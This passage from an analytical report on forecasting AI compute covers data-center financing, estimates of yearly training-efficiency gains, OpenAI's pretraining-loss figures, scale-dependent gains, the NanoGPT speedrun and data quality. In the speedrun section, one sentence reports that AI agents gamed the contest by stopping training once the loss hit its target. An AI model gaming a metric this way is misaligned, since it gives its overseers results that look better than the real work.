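If both trends continued for a year after the two were equal, the companies would have to cover about 28% of their spending by borrowing, issuing shares or using savings. After two years, they would have to cover 48% this way. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already passed the point where the two are equal by early 2026, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

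If the companies instead lost access to outside money and limited their spending to their cash flow, their spending would grow by 23% a year. Since the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year, the compute they buy could still grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year, compared with 2.5 on the current spending trend. The higher rate matches the recent growth in AI chip sales.

So far, outside money is available. FactSet (2026) reports that all five companies are turning to debt, new shares and leases. AI developers with much smaller revenues can borrow too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the program:

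| What the debt pays for | Amount | Who supports the debt |
|---|---|---|
| More than one gigawatt of Google TPU systems | $34.5 billion | Broadcom supports $30 billion of it |
| Five data center sites with 1.43 gigawatts of computing power capacity | $15.2 billion | Google |

Separate companies borrow the money and own the equipment and buildings. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt on the TPU systems. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the data centers and leases their capacity to Anthropic. Broadcom and Google have promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop.

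Broadcom's support makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the debt it supports pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported debt pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. Those lenders still provided $4.5 billion, which suggests that investors will take some risk on Anthropic without a guarantee.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That looks right for projects opening in 2027, many of which are already funded, but it is less certain for 2028. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers by then. At the price of the first deal, the computing systems alone would cost nearly $700 billion, about what the five cloud companies expected to spend on all their capital projects in fiscal 2026. Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion on the first deal, so it could not offer the same support 20 times without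 taking on far more risk.

A shortage of money would also delay opening dates well before it stopped construction. Suppliers of on-site power systems now commonly ask for 10% to 15% of the price in advance to hold a place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A developer who cannot pay early has to order later, and the opening date then depends again on the full lead time for generators.

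## Measuring efficiency gains in training

Chips, buildings, power and money limit physical compute, but forecasting effective compute also requires a yearly rate of efficiency gains. Published estimates of this rate range from less than 2× to about 60× a year. These estimates include gains from better data as well as better algorithms. In small experiments by Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*), data accounted for most of the gain.

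Measuring efficiency gains directly would mean training one model with an old method and another with a modern method, using the same amount of compute, and comparing the results. This would be very expensive at the scale of today's largest models, so researchers mostly compare models that have already been released. They need each model's training compute and release date, and a measure of ability that works for both old and new models. But many developers no longer disclose training compute, and most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, become too easy within a year or two.

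### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed result

One way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a level of performance and find the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it by each date. Researchers then fit a line to the logarithm of these record amounts over time, and its slope gives the rate at which the required compute falls.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency gains in image recognition by rebuilding well-known classifiers and finding how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, according to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). This is an average of 1.7-fold a year, or a halving about every 15 months.

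A more recent example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. That is a 33-fold gain in roughly two years, or nearly 6-fold a year. But the contest measures time, not FLOP, so some of the gain may come from code that keeps the chips busier. The volunteers have also spent two years optimising for a single small target.

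Aaron Scher applied the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.) Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then calculated a separate rate for each of 12 index levels. The rates varied enormously:

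| Minimum index score | Models that set a compute record | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |

The median rate was 16-fold a year. The figure of 60 in the title is a weighted average of nine levels, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, and it depends heavily on two of the levels. Without the level at 45, the average falls from 57 to about 25, and without the level at 25 as well, it falls to 17. The median therefore summarizes these data better than the figure in the title.

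Estimated yearly gains can be extreme when models with similar performance are released close together. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold drop were repeated every month, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. More likely, Grok 4 used much more compute than its performance required. But Scher's average doesn't depend only on such cases, since it was still 44 times a year without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics considered especially inefficient.

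Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved at a rate of about 40 times a year. But the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it uses more compute at inference despite its smaller size, which offsets some of the saving in training.

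After allowing for these problems and for earlier research, Scher guessed that the rate was about 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. In September 2025, the most efficient model to score at least 65 on the index had used about 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach that score with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP. A forecaster can now check this prediction if the index still uses comparable tests.

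### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used in training. Researchers can add a term for time and fit the formula to many models at once. The time term then represents the improvement that greater resources do not explain.

Ho and colleagues used a scaling law for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss L is a measure of the model's prediction errors:

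L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values. D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable.

To add time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow each year:

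N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and d are the rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + d. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore halves every ln(2)/(a + d) years. For example, if a is 0.35 and d is 0.64, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (e^0.99) each year, and the compute needed halves every 8.4 months.

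Ho and colleagues also arrived at that halving time as their central estimate. They fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The 95% interval was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5 to 64 times a year, while the central estimate stayed at about 3 times a year.

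The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these fitted almost as well, so the data can't rule out gains that depend on scale.

### The "Rosetta Stone" estimate

Pretraining loss doesn't capture improvements from post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a capability scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. This allows comparisons between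 models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the return to compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, because these share a training method and differ mainly in compute. Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

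With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. A developer who kept the old methods would need to increase k × ln(F) by 0.297 to match a year of progress. This means ln(F) would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The developer would therefore need e^1.77, or about 6, times as much compute.

The answer is very sensitive to k, which appears in an exponent:

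| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

A lower k implies that compute is less useful, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

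The same paper allows a rough check with two models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the capability scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, the difference corresponds to about a 520-fold increase in effective compute. If Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 used a fifth of that, GPT-5 used about five times as much compute as GPT-4. The remaining factor of about 100 would have come from better methods over 29 months, a gain of about 7-fold per year. This check shows that the central estimate fits the progress between OpenAI's main models, but it isn't independent evidence because it uses the same k.

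### Why the estimates disagree

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led both fitting studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess that training efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The review also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of a factor of 3 a year.

| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
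| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | about 3× | 1.8–5.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models up to 2025, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× weighted average | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |
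| Ho's review, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring two kinds of progress. Catch-up efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is how much more a leading developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. Suppose a developer reaches a new level of ability with 10^26 FLOP, and a competitor matches it a year later with 10^25. Catch-up efficiency is a factor of 10 per year, but it doesn't follow that another run of 10^26 FLOP would now match what the old method could have done with 10^27.

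Unlike leaders, followers know that the result is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it copied while using 3% of the training compute. This would usually be counted as an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold, but if the original model's training is included, the total is 103% of the original compute.

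Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2025 for this reason. Scher argues that an estimate of catch-up should include them, because followers do use existing models. This is reasonable for estimating how soon a small company could copy a capability. But a forecast of frontier effective compute should leave out distillation gains, since copying an existing model doesn't by itself produce a better one. Developers rarely say whether they used distillation, so no dataset cleanly separates models that used it from those that didn't.

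Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. Developers may tune new models for popular tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Models older than a test had neither advantage. Ho thinks correcting for this would lower the estimates only slightly, because recent models also do better on tasks their developers did not target. Scher's index may be more affected than most, because it gives a lot of weight to recent tests of AI agents, which few developers were training for in 2023.

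Most compute estimates leave out post-training. If a model used 10^24 FLOP in pretraining and another 10^24 in post-training, counting only the pretraining would double its apparent efficiency. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most models in the sample, although Grok 4 is an exception. The error has probably grown since then because developers have been expanding post-training.

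Estimates that measure only pretraining loss understate efficiency gains because they leave out post-training improvements. For example, Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests.

### Whitfill's criticism of the fitted estimates

Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could seriously bias the result. If developers with better methods also use more compute, the formula counts some of the gains from their methods as gains from compute.

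Consider two developers, one with ten times the compute of the other. Each one's compute grows fourfold a year, and each one's methods become three times as efficient. A researcher who doesn't know how their methods differ estimates the return to compute by comparing the two:

| Larger developer's methods, compared with the smaller one's | Apparent effect of ten times the compute | Estimated yearly efficiency gain | True gain |
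|---|---|---|---|
| Equally efficient | 10× effective compute | 3.0× | 3× |
| Three times as efficient | 30× effective compute | 1.3× | 3× |
| Half as efficient | 5× effective compute | 8.7× | 3× |

The fit understates the efficiency gain when the larger developers in the sample also have better methods, because the estimated effect of compute is then too large, and it overstates the gain when those developers are wasteful.

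Ho accepts that the criticism could be devastating for the 2024 estimate and reports that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If "nine times slower" refers to the exponential growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13% a year.

The 2025 method avoids much of this problem because it estimates the return to compute within each Llama family, where the methods are the same. But the estimate relies on 12 models from one company. Tracking compute records doesn't require an estimate of the return to compute, and it gives faster rates.

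Ho's broader reply is that several approaches with different weaknesses all point to gains of several times a year. One compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about as much compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. People inside AI companies give similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. These figures aren't fully independent, since the researchers often use the same models and compute estimates, but a true rate as low as 13% would be hard to reconcile with all of them.

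A reasonable central estimate for annual gains in frontier effective compute is 4 to 6 times, with a range of 2 to 10. For catch-up efficiency, 10 to 20 times a year fits the recent data better. The frontier range still leaves a lot of uncertainty, because over three years a gain of 2 times a year compounds to 8 times, while a gain of 10 times a year compounds to 1,000 times.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

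In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI measures the loss on a part of its internal code that it keeps out of training, and reports it as log-perplexity, the average surprise per token. Lower values mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models score below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%. At 0.76, the loss of the model that began to produce major mathematical results for OpenAI, the probability is about 47%.

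METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until about February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law with steady growth in effective compute, loss would fall more and more slowly. The acceleration therefore suggests that effective compute grew much faster in 2026, if the measurements are comparable.

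Loss did not fall steadily in the earlier period, however. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused compute all at once. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work.

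If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the long-run rate. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 by November 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. The 2026 rate is less than three times that average. Extending the 2026 slope assumes that OpenAI can repeat every year a gain that may have taken two or three years to prepare.

### Problems with the loss measurements

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so the change can affect the score even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.90 becomes about 0.95. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it came too early to explain the drop in 2026. Mustafa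 Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would allow comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

The test set is also small, and it contains only OpenAI's code. A newer model might do better because its training data include more code of that kind, without improving similarly on other text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact.

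Microsoft's results make this less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably couldn't train the model on OpenAI's code. But the test is only one outside result, and it doesn't confirm the larger drop below 0.8.

Another problem is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. It must be above zero, because a loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible for real code. The same fall in loss represents a larger improvement when a model is closer to the floor. The table shows how the improvement represented by a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 depends on where the floor is, assuming that ten times more effective compute always shrinks the gap above the floor by about 21%.

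| Assumed floor | Gap at a loss of 0.90 | Gap at a loss of 0.80 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3× |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 9× |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 58× |

The same measured improvement could therefore represent a modest gain or a very large one.

### Loss and capability

Pretraining loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which developers reward a model for good results. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and the article also publishes the loss curve for Anthropic's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports its comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the "Rosetta Stone"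 scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. Much of this gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable.

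Differences in how well models use long outputs may help explain why OpenAI's loss shows a sharp acceleration in 2026 while broader capability indexes do not. METR researchers proposed in December that models differ in this way, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. If developers improved models' use of long outputs between 2023 and 2025 while pretraining stalled, capability would have risen steadily even though loss hardly moved. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

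### Separating efficiency from added compute

Even a perfect loss curve would not show how much of the improvement came from efficiency, because loss depends on effective compute. A ninefold rise in effective compute produces the same loss whether the developer used nine times as many FLOP with the old method, the same number with a method nine times as efficient, or three times as many with a method three times as efficient.

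To separate the two factors, a researcher needs to know the training compute behind each point on the curve, which OpenAI hasn't published. The researcher also needs a scaling law for at least one fixed method, to calculate how far extra compute alone would have reduced the loss.

Anthropic's Kaplan says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used much less, IT之家 reports. That is at most five times as much as GPT-4 used. If their training compute had followed the frontier trend of growing fivefold a year since GPT-4, it would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by early 2026, at least 25 times what these models used. Some of the 2026 models are small and were never intended to be at the frontier, and the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But the disclosure suggests that much of Anthropic's recent progress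 came from better data, algorithms and post-training, since the growth in compute was too small to explain it.

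## Testing whether training gains come from a few sources and depend on scale

The yearly rates in the previous section treat training efficiency as a single multiplier that rises steadily. Anyone who projects these rates forward assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements, that each improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, and that most leading developers will have it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give reasons of varying strength to doubt all three assumptions.

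### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose an old method reaches some level of performance with training compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale.

If f is constant, one small experiment is enough to determine the gain at every scale. If f changes with C, the gain depends on scale, and a small experiment can give a badly wrong estimate of the method's gain in a large run.

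This happens whenever the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose the loss above its floor falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − a/b), which is constant if a and b are equal. If b is larger, f keeps growing as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything else.

### Two changes behind most of the reconstructed gain

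Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

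| Component | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization, which keeps values inside the network stable | Moved from after each layer to before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer, the rule for updating parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding, which represents word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function, a simple calculation inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
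| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates | Several common versions | under 1.05× |

The combined effect of these gains is smaller than their product. If the gains multiplied, reverting four of the components together would have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard architecture for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

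Replacing a modern model's parts with older ones, one at a time, can exaggerate the value of each newer part. An old part may work worse in a modern model than it did among the parts of its own time, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. A forecaster who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers would overstate the combined gain for the same reason.

Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. That makes f(C) proportional to C^0.28, so the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute at equal loss nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A Transformer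 with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later refinements gave roughly the same gain at every size tested.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from this correction, which comes to about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3×10^22 and 18 times at 10^24. The formula assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, which is uncertain for many models.

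Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated both changes to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
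| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the log gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold. Other writers still quote totals from earlier versions of the paper, such as the 21,400-fold gain in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026).

The share from scale-dependent changes could be even higher. About three-quarters of the last factor, in log terms, comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume these models give a constant 2-times gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. It is 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10^20 FLOP in the other, so its size is unclear. If the gain is 7 times, three scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of the log total.

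The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This is weak evidence against the reconstruction, because Whitfill's criticism suggests that 22,000 may be about ten times too high.

### Extrapolating from very small models

The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM run used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The figure of 352 therefore depends on trends from tiny models continuing while compute grows another 100,000-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho objects that the amount of scale dependence could change with scale.

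The total gain is very sensitive to the two exponents. If the gap between them were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Over 11 years, that range corresponds to a gain of only 1.8 to 2.6 times a year, around a central rate of 2.1. The yearly rate is therefore more reliable than the total, provided the trends stay straight.

Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hid some of the Transformer's advantage on long texts. At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolation gives a 77-fold advantage, compared with earlier estimates of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. Those estimates support the first part of the extrapolation but provide little evidence about the advantage at 10^22 FLOP.

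For a forecast that starts in 2026, the choice of reference method matters more than the exact exponents. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept the same mixture-of-experts Transformer and simply trained larger versions of it, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but would not grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. The reference should be a recent Transformer, because a Transformer's scaling law already includes the gains from extra compute, and multiplying it by a rate measured against LSTMs counts those gains twice.

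The experiments also leave out most gains from data and post-training, and all innovations after 2023. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before a developer can reward it, but Forethought found no study that measures f(C) for it. Scale dependence also can't explain all progress. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

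### Many small steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest from the previous section, measures progress at a fixed small scale without extrapolation. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model with about 124 million parameters until its loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28. Because the hardware and data stay the same, bigger budgets and better data can't explain the 33-fold speedup.

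No single change dominated the contest, whose 82 records cut training time by an average of about 4% each. Even the Muon optimizer, the contest's best-known invention, only cut it from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). METR found that contestants reduced the time by another 57% from record 19 onward, with no step contributing more than 8%. Each 1% reduction took roughly 16 hours of work throughout that period, so there was little sign that ideas were running out.

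Progress since the Transformer can therefore come from many small improvements, at least at this scale. The contest started with a Transformer, so it could not include the switch to that architecture, which is the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' account.

The speedup took two years, but much of the research behind it was older. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which gave a 31-fold speedup, by the origin of their ideas:

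| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

In the first 20 records, contestants were mainly catching up with published research, so the rate of nearly sixfold a year implied by the contest's own dates is misleading. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach instead treats the speedup as progress since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and gets about 1.6 times a year at fixed data and model size. METR reports that Whitfill's separate analysis gives a similar rate.

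Gundlach also used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record. Faster code and higher chip utilization made training only about 1.1 times faster over the whole contest, so nearly all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations. But the 2024 starting code was already fast, which left less room to improve code speed and chip utilization.

### How far the speedrun generalises

Contestants tune everything to one very short run. A student team described this in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) after setting a record of 81.2 seconds in May. Their run had only about 1,450 steps, and several newer optimizers failed because they rely on slow-moving averages that need more steps to become useful. Methods that would help in longer runs may therefore fail in the contest.

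The speedrun can also reward tricks that would not help elsewhere. When METR set AI agents to work on it, the agents found ways to stop training as soon as the loss reached the target, which the contest's maintainer rejected as too brittle. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the accepted changes are unlikely to scale. By June, Wang (2026) had reported that an AI system lowered the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.3. A saving this small in such a heavily tuned run may not carry over to other models.

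But the larger improvements seem to carry over. Gundlach found similar, though slightly smaller, gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the contest's. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models, adopted Muon. The engineer Andrej Karpathy used many of the contest's ideas in nanochat, an open-source project that trains a model to GPT-2's level for about $73 (Willison, 2026), compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019.

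The "Origin" experiments account for a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while Gundlach's rate from the speedrun contest implies a 6.8-fold gain. Some of the difference may come from tuning that works only at small scale, but Gundlach thinks the experiments probably also missed some innovations.

### Better data as the main source

The speedrun holds data fixed, so it may exclude the largest source of progress. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10 times a year would make the newer model a million times as efficient. The differences between their architectures look too small to explain a gain that large.

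Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gain comes from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks. Millidge also cites spending on training data written or checked by people, noting that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had about $1 billion in revenue.

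This evidence is suggestive at best. High spending on data shows that developers value it, but doesn't show how much compute it saves, and Millidge says the argument rests mainly on experience in the field. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel similarly doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data.

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, and Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind. They chose a representative public model recipe and data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The results at 10^19 FLOP were:

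| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both, measured together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Multiplying the two separately measured gains predicts a 44-fold total gain, with data accounting for about two-thirds of it in log terms. Measuring them jointly implies a gain of only about 15-fold. Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores multiply in compute only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a forecaster should use the joint figure.

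How much is gained from better data depends heavily on the tests used. In the experiment, training on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, gave worse results than training on the older web pages used for GPT-2. The Pile's varied sources probably help little with simple English questions, but they might help with other tasks.

Gundlach estimates a smaller gain from data quality, about 2 to 4 times since GPT-2 for a fixed amount of data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by reusing a small dataset many times. Karpathy's later versions matched it with far fewer training tokens, partly because they used more varied text and repeated less of it. Gundlach therefore attributes much of the apparent data gain to better use of data, but finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

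Some gains from better data may also shrink with scale. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, but large ones can make use of mediocre text, and strict filtering may force developers to repeat the same material many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute rose, until no filtering was best. For such a method f(C) falls as C grows, so Patel and Han's factor of 12 could be too high for frontier models. But Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or expert-written examples, which may matter more at the frontier.

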